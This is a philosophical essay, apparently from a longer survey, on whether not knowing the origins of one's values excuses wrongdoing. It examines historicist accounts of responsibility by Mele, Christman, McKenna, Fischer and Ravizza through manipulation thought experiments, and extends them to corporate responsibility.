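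Not knowing where one's values came from seems to be an excuse only if the source was bad. If Owen has forgotten that he got his values from a wise and fair-minded grandmother, he has not lost any evidence against them. Knowing the source is not enough either, because Owen also needs to know whether it was any good. He might know that his father taught him to despise debtors without knowing that his father, who blamed his bankruptcy on customers who never paid, had gambled the money away.

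Like Ray, who could see the apprentice's face, Owen has evidence in front of him. If he was patient with tenants until yesterday, he might notice that he has changed, or a colleague might ask him what is wrong. So his excuse is strongest on the first morning and gets weaker each time he ignores these signs.

*Socializing Responsibility* (2018) describes a harder case. People decide whom to believe partly by signs of reliability, and society distributes these signs unevenly, so someone may "believe virtuously but falsely". If every teacher, priest and employer whom Owen had reason to respect despised debtors, he may have done his best with the evidence he had, which could well reduce his blame. But in that case he would know where he got his view, because everyone he had reason to respect held it.

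Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, found that ordinary people's tendency to call a manipulated person unfree depended on whether they thought the manipulation had damaged his psychological capacities. One form of damage Sripada has in mind is corrupted information. A manipulator who wants a boy to grow up to kill a particular woman might let him hear only bad things about her and make sure he never sees anyone settle a quarrel peacefully. The boy then lacks information about the woman and about other ways to live, and whether he knows who arranged his upbringing seems much less important. People could be mistaken about such cases, but if Sripada is right about what their judgments depend on, their sympathy for victims of manipulation does not support excusing someone only because he doesn't know where his values came from.

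### The lost chance to resist

A person cannot resist an influence that he does not notice. This might be a second way for ignorance to excuse, and the philosopher John Christman has the best-known account of what resistance has to do with owning one's values. He set it out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which is about autonomy, or self-government. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

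- he did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if he had attended to it
- this lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection
- his self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception

Suppose that Owen's father talked about unpaid bills every night at supper, and Owen picked up his contempt without noticing. Whether Owen is autonomous with respect to his contempt depends on what he would have done at 15 if he had noticed the effect the talk was having on him. He is autonomous if he would have thought about it sensibly and gone along with it, but not if he would have gone along only because he was too frightened to think.

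Under Christman's condition, someone can be autonomous without knowing where a value came from. If the condition supports an excuse, the excuse covers only people who would have resisted the values they now have. Even that needs further argument, because a loss of autonomy might not remove blame.

Christman deliberately leaves the matter to the person's own judgement. He argues that, for any process we say destroys autonomy, we can imagine somebody who autonomously wants his choices formed that way. But in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he admits that two problems remain. One is that what a person would have done may depend on accidents. Owen might have resisted his father's talk on a day when they had quarrelled, but not on the day after. The other is that we can dislike how we came by something we are glad to have. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate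 the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who taught him.

Mele objected that approving of how a desire develops does not keep a person in control of it. He imagined Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and that it would be best to get rid of her desire, but she cannot. Weimer (2009) reports in *Beyond History* that Mele concluded that someone who has a desire autonomously must either be able to shed it or not rationally judge it best to shed it. Alice knows exactly where her desire came from, but this does not help her get rid of it. But people often give up values without knowing where they got them. Owen might come to think better of debtors simply by making friends with one.

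Christman later changed his test from whether the person would have resisted to whether the person would reject the trait after reflecting on its history. A reviewer of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this test is still too weak. A person could spend his life "in the deepest dogmatic slumber" and count as fully autonomous, as long as he would have been satisfied with his commitments if he had examined them. The reviewer wants at least some actual reflection. This seems reasonable, but people can reflect on whether their commitments are good without finding out how they acquired them.

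Robert Kane described a more complete loss of the chance to resist. Most methods of control frustrate their victims. A prisoner, for example, knows that he wants to leave and can't. Kane's covert controller arranges in advance for his victims to want to do exactly what he wants, so they do as they please and never feel thwarted. Kane discussed the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, where planners condition the residents from childhood to want only what they can have.

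Kane used such cases against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. *Compatibilism, Implantation, and Covert Control* describes the classical compatibilist idea that freedom is simply the ability to do as one pleases. The residents can do this, yet many readers think they are not free.

Although the control is covert, the victims' ignorance does not seem to be what makes them unfree. Suppose the planners put up a notice that explains the whole scheme. If they have done their work well, the residents will read it, decide that the scheme is excellent and go back to what they were doing. If they were unfree before, it is hard to see how the notice could have freed them. A controller does need secrecy if his victims would rebel on finding out, and telling them the truth would give them a real chance to resist. But we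 would then excuse what they did earlier because he had kept that chance from them, so we would not extend the excuse to a man who had merely lost track of where his values came from when nobody was hiding it from him.

### An earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver for a crash he was too drunk to avoid, because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone might argue that Owen isn't to blame for what he does out of contempt, because nobody knows how his contempt arose and so we cannot trace it to anything he chose.

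However, Owen may have made such a choice without remembering it, just as the driver may not remember drinking. The lack of memory could make it harder for other people to find out whether Owen is to blame, but that is a different matter from whether he is.

In 2005 Manuel Vargas raised a more serious problem for tracing. His character Jeff is a middle manager who is rude and inconsiderate to the employees he lays off. At 15, Jeff deliberately turned himself into a jerk because he had noticed that jerks did well with girls. But Vargas doubts that Jeff could reasonably have foreseen at that age that he would one day mistreat people while laying them off. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat people badly in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as part of a wider disagreement about how specific foresight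 has to be.

Fischer and Tognazzini's answer seems better in Jeff's case, since being a jerk more or less means treating people badly. It would be less convincing if he had only practised being blunt and had slowly become cruel. In either case, his responsibility depends on what he could foresee at 15, not on what he remembers now. If he hit his head tomorrow and forgot that he had changed himself, he would be no less to blame for how he treated his employees yesterday.

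We also need tracing only when the agent lacks something that blame requires at the time of the act, as the drunk driver lacks control of his car. Owen knows what he is doing to Mrs Doyle and does it willingly, so anyone who thinks ill will is enough for blame has no reason to ask what he was like at 15.

### Five versions of Owen

We can compare these views by changing how Owen got his contempt and whether he knows where it came from. In every version, he treats Mrs Doyle the same way and thinks he is right to. His contempt is also always unsheddable, meaning that he is psychologically unable to give it up for now.

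In two versions, the contempt comes from his father, who argued about debtors at supper and let Owen answer back. Owen would have gone along with this if he had attended to it. He remembers the suppers in one version and has forgotten them in the other. In the next two, the technician implanted the contempt last night. Until then Owen was patient with tenants, and he would have fought the change if he had been awake. The firm has sent him a letter explaining what it did in one version, but not in the other. In the last version, Owen thought he was too soft for his job, so he paid the technician to implant the contempt and then erase his memory of the arrangement.

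Talbert would blame Owen in all five versions. He thinks we care about how other people weigh their desires against our well-being, and that we can judge this correctly without knowing whether they helped make themselves that way. Whether Owen meets Christman's condition depends on whether he would have resisted. Mele denies that a value is authentically a person's own if he got it in a way that bypassed his capacities to control his mental life and left him unable to shed it, unless he arranged the bypassing himself. Rosen and Zimmerman ask whether Owen's mistaken moral view results from something he did knowing it was wrong.

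| How Owen got his contempt | Talbert | Christman's 1991 condition | Mele's condition | Rosen and Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From his father, and he knows | To blame | Autonomous | His own | Excused, unless he once knowingly avoided thinking about it |
| From his father, and he does not know | To blame | Autonomous | His own | The same |
| From the technician, and he knows | To blame | Not autonomous | Not his own | Excused, unless he knows he should think again and does not |
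| From the technician, and he does not know | To blame | Not autonomous | Not his own | Excused |
| He arranged it and forgot | To blame | Autonomous | His own | To blame if he knew that arranging it was wrong |

Christman and Mele were writing about autonomy, so their columns bear on blame only if a person is less to blame for acting on a value that is not his own. Even on that assumption, Owen's knowledge makes no difference to the result in either column. It can make a difference for Rosen and Zimmerman, but only because the letter might make Owen realise that he ought to reconsider. If he then decided not to, he would commit a benighting act. In the version without the letter, his ignorance helps him by preventing this further fault.

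The Owen who arranged the change knows as little about where his values came from as the other Owens do, and he got his contempt overnight from a machine. Few people would accept either fact as an excuse if they knew he had paid for the change. He would have a better case if he had asked only to be made firmer and the technician had made him contemptuous. He could then say, as Vargas says of Jeff, that he had not foreseen what he would become.

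Some of the verdicts would change if Owen's history were different. If his father had punished him for every question, Owen would fail Christman's condition whether or not he remembered the suppers, because fear would have inhibited his reflection.

### How much do people know about the sources of their attitudes?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know what influences their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer those further to the right. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected them, almost all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour often guess at a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

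Critics have disputed how much this shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers find many of these influences by comparing groups of people, which no single participant can do. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured whichever they saw last. If so, the shoppers were not simply wrong to deny that position had influenced their choice.

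In a study published in 2013, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and their colleagues asked voters during a Swedish general election campaign about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They used sleight of hand to change some of the answers so that each voter seemed to belong to the other side, then asked the voters to explain the answers on the sheet. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, a failure the researchers call choice blindness, and 92% of the voters accepted the altered overall score. Afterwards, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, compared with at most 10% of voters in polls.

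Some of these voters may have had no firm opinion on the issue. Someone who defends an altered answer about a tax also might not defend an altered view about cruelty. But like the hypnotised students who found fault with Dan, the voters gave sincere reasons for an attitude that came from a researcher's trick.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman reviews other evidence of this kind, though he says his selection is partial. People tend to take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. They find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad, and they often misidentify the motives for what they do. Christman thinks autonomy does not require accurate self-knowledge, partly because so few people have it.

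None of these researchers measured whether people know where their basic values came from. But people who can miss an influence from five minutes ago are probably no better at reconstructing one that lasted fifteen years. Their values probably come partly from their temperament, their parents and friends, and conversations they have forgotten. They may remember a few of these influences, but they can hardly know how much each contributed.

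So if ignorance of origins excused by itself, it would excuse almost everyone for almost everything their values lead them to do. A sceptic about responsibility might accept this, but most sceptics, like Hospers, argue from how people are formed, not from what they know about it. If ignorance of origins removed blame, it would also remove praise. Dana, who thinks that apprentices deserve patience, may be no better than Owen at saying where her values came from, but it would be odd to deny her credit for her patience because of that.

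It would also be strange if people could lose the excuse by doing a little research. Suppose Ray, the foreman, mocks an apprentice on Monday, finds his father's letters about training the softness out of him on Tuesday, and mocks another apprentice on Wednesday. If ignorance excused by itself, he would have an excuse on Monday but not on Wednesday, even though his contempt and his reasons for acting on it had not changed. The letters might make him more to blame on Wednesday if they gave him a reason to reconsider, but he could still be to blame on Monday.

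### What changes when someone learns the source

Suppose the firm's letter reaches Owen a week after he turned Mrs Doyle away. It shows that the firm would have given him this contempt whatever debtors were like, so he can no longer treat it as something he learned from twenty years at the front desk. But the letter does not prove that his contempt is unjustified, since a firm could also implant a good value, such as kindness to widows.

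Philosophers call an explanation of where a belief came from debunking when it gives the person who holds the belief a reason to abandon it. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a distinction that those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected. It troubled him to think that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White argued in 2010 that it is harder than it seems to explain why the cause of a belief should count against it. He suggested that such cases may often trouble us because they remind us that equally sensible people disagree with us.

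White's point fits Cohen's case better than Owen's, because Oxford and Harvard both teach by giving arguments, while the technician gave Owen none. But if White is even partly right, Owen could have learned some of what he learns from the letter by talking to the colleague at the next desk, who is sensible and gives tenants more time.

The letter does give Owen a duty to re-examine his contempt. If he cannot get rid of it yet, he can ask his colleague to deal with tenants who are in arrears, or at least refuse them quietly. If he carries on as before, he is more to blame for the next refusal than he was for refusing Mrs Doyle. Merely being unsure where a value came from would not require all this, or he would have to do it for nearly all his values. But Owen has learned from the letter that someone wanted to make him harsh.

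But Owen has to re-examine his contempt using the values he now has, and his contempt is one of them. He might read the letter and conclude that the firm did him a favour, because he used to be a pushover.

Robert Young suggested in 1980 that people are autonomous if they can become aware of how society formed them and either identify with their desires or free themselves of the ones they don't want. Christman replied in 1991 that someone could condition a person so strongly that the conditioning would also control whether he identified with his desires once he knew their source. Weimer makes a similar point about values that a manipulator has placed at the centre of a person's identity. The victim can still reflect, but he will usually judge other parts of his life by those values and rarely judge the values themselves.

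In his later work, Christman describes a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. He says her autonomy is clearly in question if she would disavow her devotion on learning this. This is plausible, but it implies that her autonomy is more in question if her kidnappers were careless than if they were thorough, since thorough kidnappers would have made sure that she would be grateful to them on learning the truth, and so would not disavow her devotion.

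Christman answers that her reflection does not count if something has distorted it in a way that guarantees the outcome. He mentions drugs, intimidation, and an education that leaves very little room for questions. This would exclude the thorough kidnappers, but we would then need to know which influences distort reflection, and asking whether the victim approves of them cannot tell us. Weimer doubts that the method can work at all, because two people with exactly the same psychology will react the same way to the same story about their past, even if only one of them was brainwashed. Christman could reply that only one of them is reflecting under a distorting influence, but he would then be relying on their different histories rather than on how they would react.

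Owen is in a better position than this. The technician gave him one new value and left the others alone, so he can ask whether his contempt fits with his views on fairness, or with how he would have wanted a clerk to treat his own mother after a funeral. Christman recommends this kind of piecemeal reflection, which does not require Owen to step outside all of his values at once. It would fail only if someone had also implanted the values he used to check his contempt. Christman pointed out in 1991 that a manipulator could give a person a coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life. Such a person could read the letter, check his contempt against everything else he cared about, and find nothing wrong.

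## What kind of past might responsibility require?

Historicists think that someone whose implanted values all fit together could still have an excuse because of how she acquired them. But they disagree about which histories excuse people and whether a responsible person needs a history at all. Mele has defended historicism since the 1990s, mainly by describing pairs of people who have the same values but acquired them in different ways.

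### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. In Cyr's version, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a journal manuscript, which she would not otherwise have done.

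There is nothing wrong with reviewing a manuscript, so this pair tests our judgements about credit more than about blame. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, quote a grimmer pair from Mele's later work. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholeheartedly behind it, so he freely made himself wholehearted. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don. Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth, and her character ruled out even a desire to hurt anyone seriously. While she slept, psychologists erased the values that conflicted with Chuck's and gave her his. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. She still has her memories, so the desire surprises her. After thinking it over, she finds that it fits her values,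 makes a plan and kills him that afternoon.

Chuck and Sally care about the same things when they kill, and we can suppose they are equally good at noticing, weighing and acting on reasons. Many people still judge that Chuck is responsible for killing Don but Sally is not responsible for killing George. If they are right, responsibility depends on more than a person's psychology when she acts. The obvious remaining difference is that Chuck made himself cruel, while other people made Sally cruel.

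Frankfurt and Talbert would reject this verdict on Sally, because they think that how people come by their values makes little or no difference to whether they are responsible. One could also object that Sally, unlike Chuck, has a reason to distrust her new desire, since she remembers being gentle yesterday. We can remove this difference by comparing Sally with an imagined woman, Joan, who was just as gentle but, like the Owen who hired the technician himself, paid to receive Chuck's values and to forget the deal. Joan wakes up as surprised as Sally and kills her neighbour. The two women are psychologically alike in every way that matters here, but hardly anybody would excuse Joan.

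A structuralist could say that we blame Joan for the deal, and for the killing only because it resulted from the deal, as we blame a drunk driver for a crash. Both sides accept that history matters in this indirect way, but Mele's claim is about direct responsibility, which is not wholly inherited from responsibility for something else. The structuralist could add that Chuck is responsible both for making himself cruel and for killing Don. This would explain why Chuck seems worse than Sally, but not why Sally seems to have an excuse for a murder she planned and wanted to commit. So the case for historicism depends mainly on whether we trust the judgement that Sally has an excuse.

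### What Mele's condition rules out

On Mele's 1995 account, Sally would be excused because the psychologists bypassed her capacities to control her own mental life, she cannot shed the values they gave her, and she did not arrange any of this. To shed a value is to get rid of it or weaken it significantly. As Miller explains in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, a person is practically unable to shed a value during some period if her psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions for shedding it, and those conditions will not arise in some other way during that period.

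An agent would not lose responsibility for acting on a value just because it is unsheddable. Miller's example is Kate, who is so convinced that helping people in need is good that no amount of reflection could change her mind. This reflects well on her, and it would be strange to give her less credit for helping because she could not stop wanting to.

Bypassing an agent's judgement would not be enough to rule out responsibility either. Mele's character Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. He has a couple of moderately strong urges to snack each day, and gives in on about one day in ten. A manipulator uses a subliminal message to give him another urge of the same strength, and he eats a snack. The message bypassed Carl's judgement, but Mele thinks he is plausibly responsible for eating this snack if he is responsible for eating the others.

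Cyr imagines a series of cases in which the messages get increasingly effective, until Carl is in Beth's position. It would be odd if Carl were fully responsible up to some point in the series and not responsible at all after it. Cyr admits that Mele could let responsibility fade gradually, which seems natural. Threats and exhaustion also excuse people to varying degrees, with no sharp cutoff.

Mele now defends a more specific condition. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, restates it from a book he published in 2019. Someone does not do a thing freely, and is not morally responsible for doing it, if all of the following are true:

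1. For years, until manipulators intervened, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that type of thing, let alone an intention to do it.
2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Manipulators have only just made a sudden and radical change to his values, so that doing the thing attracted him at the time. He did not agree to this, and he is not to blame or to be credited for its happening.
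4. The change ensures one of two things. Either he can intentionally do otherwise, but the only values that help him to do so are products of the manipulation and radically unlike any of the erased ones, or his new values leave him with at least a "Luther-style inability" to do otherwise.

The last phrase refers to Martin Luther's remark that he could do no other than protest against the Church. Luther was physically able to keep quiet, but given his convictions, he could not bring himself to.

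None of the four clauses mentions what the person knows about his history. Knowing beforehand can matter, because Sally could not consent to a procedure nobody had told her about. But if the psychologists had left her a note afterward explaining everything, she would still meet the condition, as long as reading it did not bring back any of her old values.

Miller's character Jason shows why such a note might not help. Jason devoted his life to charity until neuroscientists replaced his values overnight. He now thinks the world would be better without the "weaklings" he used to care about, and supposes that he must have finally seen the truth about them. Owen similarly believed, mistakenly, that years of listening to tenants had taught him to despise debtors. But the neuroscientists made it impossible for Jason to shed his new values for a year, so he would keep them even if someone corrected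 his mistake.

Mele's condition covers very few people. It does not apply to Ray, the foreman, because he never had a gentle set of values for anyone to erase. It may not even apply to Owen on the morning after the technician's visit, if in his patient years he had occasionally wanted to snap at a tenant. Ray and Owen might still be excused for other reasons, since Mele claims only that meeting the condition is enough to excuse someone. He made the condition narrow because one good counterexample would be enough to refute structuralism, and he wanted the most convincing ones.

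### Does a responsible person need a past?

Mele's requirement is negative. A responsible person must not have a history like Sally's, but he does not need any particular history instead. Similarly, an employer may refuse to hire anyone with a criminal record without requiring a record of good deeds. Under a positive requirement, a responsible person would need to have already done certain things, or at least had the chance to do them.

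Mele's reason for caution is a thought experiment about Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence as an adult. She already has beliefs, desires and values, and she can easily shed any of them. If she can shed them instantly, Mele sees no reason why her values could not be her own from the first moment. She would then seem capable of being responsible for her first action, despite having no past.

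Athena's ability to shed her values is important to this argument. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) discusses Michael McKenna's example of Suzie, who lacks this ability. A god creates Suzie in an instant as a healthy woman who seems to be 30. She can control herself and respond to reasons, but some of her values are unsheddable, and she has false beliefs about how she acquired them. Nobody bypassed her judgement as the psychologists bypassed Sally's, because she had no judgement to bypass. But she has never had a chance to use her judgement on those values either. If we treat values fixed at creation as compelled, the 1995 account counts against her being responsible. Mele's newer condition doesn't apply to her, since she did not have different values for years beforehand.

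In 2004 McKenna thought it natural to say that Suzie acts freely. He argued that if the same god had created a baby who grew up to be exactly like her, that woman would be responsible. But in 2016 he proposed a positive requirement that Suzie does not meet. Any unsheddable values that help to produce a person's action must have come from a history in which that person had the opportunity to critically assess, endorse and sustain them. Because this requires only an opportunity, a person could meet it without knowing how she got her values. Someone who has often argued about whether debtors deserve contempt has had a chance to assess her view on the question, even if she has forgotten who taught it to her.

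Mele is not sure that Athena is possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature who sprang into existence like this would have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content from past dealings with the world. Mele therefore also describes "minutelings", cloned human bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give the complete psychology of an actual person. A minuteling wakes up with apparent memories of a whole life and survives for at most a minute. Mele says he does not know whether a minuteling would be responsible for an important moral decision he made in that minute, exactly as the original person would have made it.

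Mele attributes this uncertainty to the fact that such stories often make a gruesome murder the first act of a newly made adult, whereas an ordinary person's first responsible act is something minor, such as helping a playmate find his shoes. Mele suggests that someone who is not responsible for any part of the psychological state he acts from may not be fully responsible for the act, even if he is partly responsible.

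One could turn Mele's requirement into a positive one by adding that a responsible person must have acted at least once before. Mele says this would add very little, and that seems right. Athena could meet the new requirement by scratching her nose, and it would be strange if this made her responsible for what she did next. But his point does not count against McKenna's principle, which requires an opportunity for reflection, not just any earlier act. Anyone who wants to hold Athena responsible straight away could say that she has that opportunity because she can shed her values instantly, or that McKenna's principle does not apply to her because none of her values is unsheddable.

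### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza defend the best-known positive requirement. The process that leads to a person's action, which they call a mechanism, must not only respond to reasons but also be his own. He makes it his own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

- he sees himself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world
- he sees himself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude
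- these beliefs are based on his evidence in an appropriate way

A child might satisfy these conditions in ordinary ways. He kicks a ball through a window, sees what he has done, and learns from his neighbour's reaction that people may be angry with him for it. If he accepts this, he has begun to take responsibility for acting on impulse, and he does not have to repeat the process for every impulse he has.

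Fischer and Ravizza can say that Sally took responsibility for her ordinary decision-making mechanism, but not for the one the psychologists installed. This reply requires a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* criticizes them for relying on examples and having no principled way to do this. After all, Sally still deliberates much as she did before, and mainly her values have changed.

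Suppose we do count her new mechanism as different, and she reads the psychologists' note. She accepts that she now makes decisions this way and that other people may fairly hold it against her. She seems to have taken responsibility on good evidence. If so, learning about her history would help remove her excuse, whereas we might expect it to help excuse her if ignorance counted in favor of blame. She would also lose the excuse rather easily, because accepting that others may blame her does not make her any more able to resist Chuck's values.

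Someone who has been deceived about his past can still meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they exclude beliefs that come from deception, brainwashing or trickery. But the required beliefs concern a person's effects on the world and how others may treat him, not the origins of his values. Owen may be quite wrong about how he came to despise debtors, but he has seen people react to what he does ever since he was small. A child who behaves well partly because he thinks Father Christmas keeps a list also has plenty of better evidence that people may be pleased or cross with him, so the lie alone would not make him fail the requirement.

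Suzie's case is harder, because everything she remembers about people reacting to her is false. From her point of view, she has as much evidence as anyone else that she is a fair target for resentment. If evidence means how the past seems to her, she meets the requirement without a real history, but she fails if the evidence must come from events that actually happened. Fischer and Ravizza call taking responsibility "a genuinely historical notion", so they seem to need the stricter reading. Mele asks why they should insist on it if a newly created person could have the same view of herself. Fischer is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that such people are possible.

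Mele's character Phil makes the stricter reading less attractive. For years Phil has believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for praise or resentment. He is also kind, and he gives money to good causes and helps his neighbours. One night, surgeons implant the belief that he was wrong, without drawing on anything he has experienced. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Most people would probably agree. But he did not get his new belief from his evidence, so it seems that he has not taken responsibility in the way the stricter reading requires.

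Phil's case before the operation also raises a difficulty. If seeing oneself as a fair target is necessary for responsibility, anyone could apparently escape blame by refusing to see himself that way. Fischer and Ravizza answer that such a person would lose too much, because he would cut himself off from normal human relationships. This gives people a reason not to refuse, but it does not show that refusing would excuse them. We often blame people more for refusing to accept that anyone could have a complaint against them.

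### Bringing up a child

Children cannot choose their first values, so any plausible account of responsibility has to allow parents to influence them. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers have tried to work out when such influence is acceptable. They focus on a person's "evaluative scheme", which consists of his standards for assessing reasons, his long-term goals, his principles for deliberating and his motivation to act on all these. A person is responsible for an action only if his scheme is authentic, or at least the parts of it that led to the action are.

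Collins and de Haan explain that a person's first scheme is authentic if it does not compromise his responsibility for his future actions. A later scheme is authentic if it developed from an authentic one through changes he made under his own deliberative control. Beth's new scheme fails the second test because the brainwashers controlled the change in her values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, describing Haji's earlier work, gives the example of a child whose parents beat sweetness into her. Another girl's parents might instead explain why kindness matters and let her argue. Both girls may grow up kind, but the beatings may leave the first unable to question kindness or to understand why it is worth having. The second can assess what her parents taught her and could come to disagree with it. This difference does not depend on whether either girl knows how she came to be kind, since the first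 may remember every beating and the second may have forgotten her parents' explanations.

Ray has a better chance of being excused under this account than under Mele's condition. If his father trained the softness out of him so thoroughly that he could never take an objection seriously, his first scheme may not have been authentic. If his father let him argue and left him able to change his mind, the training gives him no excuse, however unpleasant it was. So we would have to find out how Ray's upbringing affected his judgement, and knowing that he cannot remember it would not help us much.

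The Encyclopedia raises the question of whether a manipulator could implant a set of values together with all the abilities needed to assess them. It seems Haji and Cuypers could accept this if the values were a child's first, because the child would end up in the same position as after a good education. They would still object if someone replaced an adult's existing values in this way. This difference is defensible, since only the adult loses values she had developed for herself.

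McKenna and Cyr think that cases of young children are a problem for Mele's view. Anyone who is ever responsible for what he does must at some point do the first thing for which he is responsible. He does it from values for which he is not responsible, so they are a matter of luck. Cyr argues that Beth's new values are a matter of luck in the same way, and that if the child can be responsible despite this, so can Beth. McKenna makes a similar point about two children, one of whom has just received his first values from manipulators. He says it is "just dumb luck what values they start with".

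Mele replies that ordinary children have some control over their values even before they are responsible for anything, because they learn from what happens when they act. His example is Mickey, a very nice little boy who is just reaching the age of responsibility. If manipulators gave Mickey nasty values overnight, and he was gleefully unkind to a playmate the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mele admits that his four-clause condition cannot explain this, since a small child has no long-standing values for which he is responsible. He points instead to Mickey's modest control over his old values, the great difference between those and the new ones, and how unlikely Mickey would have been to act unkindly without the manipulators.

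Cyr answers that if Mickey was not responsible for his old values, then whether he, somebody else or nobody shaped them makes no difference to his luck. This is a fair objection to the claim that Mickey's earlier control would have made him responsible. But Mele needs only the weaker claim that taking this control away is unfair to Mickey. A nasty cousin might also change Mickey in two weeks, but Mickey could at least notice how his friends reacted and think again, which the manipulators gave him no chance to do.

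Cyr thinks that a person's history can reduce responsibility but not remove it. Beth is slightly responsible for staying late on the first evening, and becomes more so as she gets opportunities to reconsider her new values. This view has the advantage of explaining how manipulated people recover. Mele also thinks they can. In one of his stories, Beth embraces her new values after a year of living by them, because they serve what she has always cared about most. Cyr asks why she could not do this immediately. Mele could say that she needed the year to find out what such a life was like, but her recovery would then depend on what she learns about the values rather than about the dean.

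### Storms and accidents

Natalie was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house while she slept and changed her values just as the psychologists had changed Sally's. The next day she killed her neighbour. Most people who excuse Sally would probably excuse Natalie too. De Marco and Cyr point out that theories based on bypassing can explain this, because a storm, like a psychologist, can bypass a person's judgement. Mele's four clauses refer to manipulators, so strictly they do not cover Natalie, but his reasons for excusing Sally do not seem to require a manipulator.

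Ernie is a harder case for these theories. The goddess Diana creates him as a zygote because she wants him to perform a certain act 30 years later and knows that, given the laws of nature, he will. He then grows up normally. No one bypasses his capacities, but many people think he is less responsible than someone with the same life whom nobody designed. Historicists do not have to agree. Fischer argues that Ernie is responsible although Sally is not, and Mele thinks this may be right.

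Other philosophers think the person in such cases is excused because they are subject to another agent's will. Gideon Yaffe compares a prisoner whose captor conditions him from childhood to be docile with someone who is confined and conditioned in the same way by misfortune alone. If the captor's victim began to develop differently, the captor would put him back on course, so "fewer lives are available" to the victim. De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator might die right after finishing his work, and his victim would seem to have just as good an excuse.

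De Marco and Cyr also describe Mac, whose truck carries a machine that changes people's values. It goes off by accident and changes the values of Claudia, who is asleep on a bus beside him, and she later kills her neighbour. In another version, Mac was already on his way to Claudia's house to do this to her. They think it would be strange if her responsibility depended on where Mac had been going. In a variation on Sally's story, the manipulators give her Chuck's values, hoping she will kill George, but she kills his son instead. On a theory that excuses her only for what the manipulators intended, she would be to blame for killing the son.

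De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing theory has some counterintuitive result, but that bypassing theories are still worth defending. The cases of Claudia and Sally support these theories more strongly than Ernie's case counts against them. People who excuse Claudia do so without asking what Mac wanted, and her ignorance of Mac does not seem to matter either. If she had woken to find an apology from him, but still had her new values and could not shed them, we would have much the same reason to excuse her.

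### Companies whose purposes change

Collins and de Haan test historicism on organisations, which they think can be responsible in their own right. In one of their examples, a company has put its workers' safety first for years when, through no fault of its own, it goes into administration. The administrator makes the company's production committee vote separately on three proposals: to cut safety engineers' hours, to delay maintenance and to raise output. Any two would be safe together, but all three would not. Each proposal gets a majority and several workers die, though every member voted for only two proposals and nobody wanted the overall result.

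Another company makes clothes ethically until its owners start selling shares to the public without consulting the company. It then has to maximise profits for its shareholders and ends up using sweatshops. Collins and de Haan argue that the principles of Mele, Haji and Cuypers, and McKenna would all excuse both companies, although in the voting case Mele's condition has to cover decision procedures as well as values. McKenna's would also excuse two new companies that have had no chance to assess how their founders set them up. One is a mining firm whose departments cut costs separately, and the combined cuts cause a dam to collapse. The other is a phone maker that cannot make a profit without using minerals that fund violence.

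These results seem wrong to Collins and de Haan because we regularly hold such companies responsible. A historicist could reply that we should blame the people involved. Collins and de Haan answer that we can add details to the cases so that no individual could have foreseen the harm or reasonably prevented it. A better reply on Mele's behalf is that selling shares is not much like brainwashing. The clothing company can still consider whether to use sweatshops. Refusing would be very expensive, but that is not obviously a Luther-style inability. If the company has no such inability, Mele's condition does not excuse it.

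Collins and de Haan keep historicism but add two principles. Under their Manipulation Principle, a person or company has an excuse if manipulation both bypassed its deliberative control and determined how it acted. The clothing company has no such excuse, because it still had to decide which factories to use and how much to pay them. But Sally also had to decide how to kill George. If planning an act is enough to show that manipulators did not determine how it was done, Sally has no excuse under this principle either.

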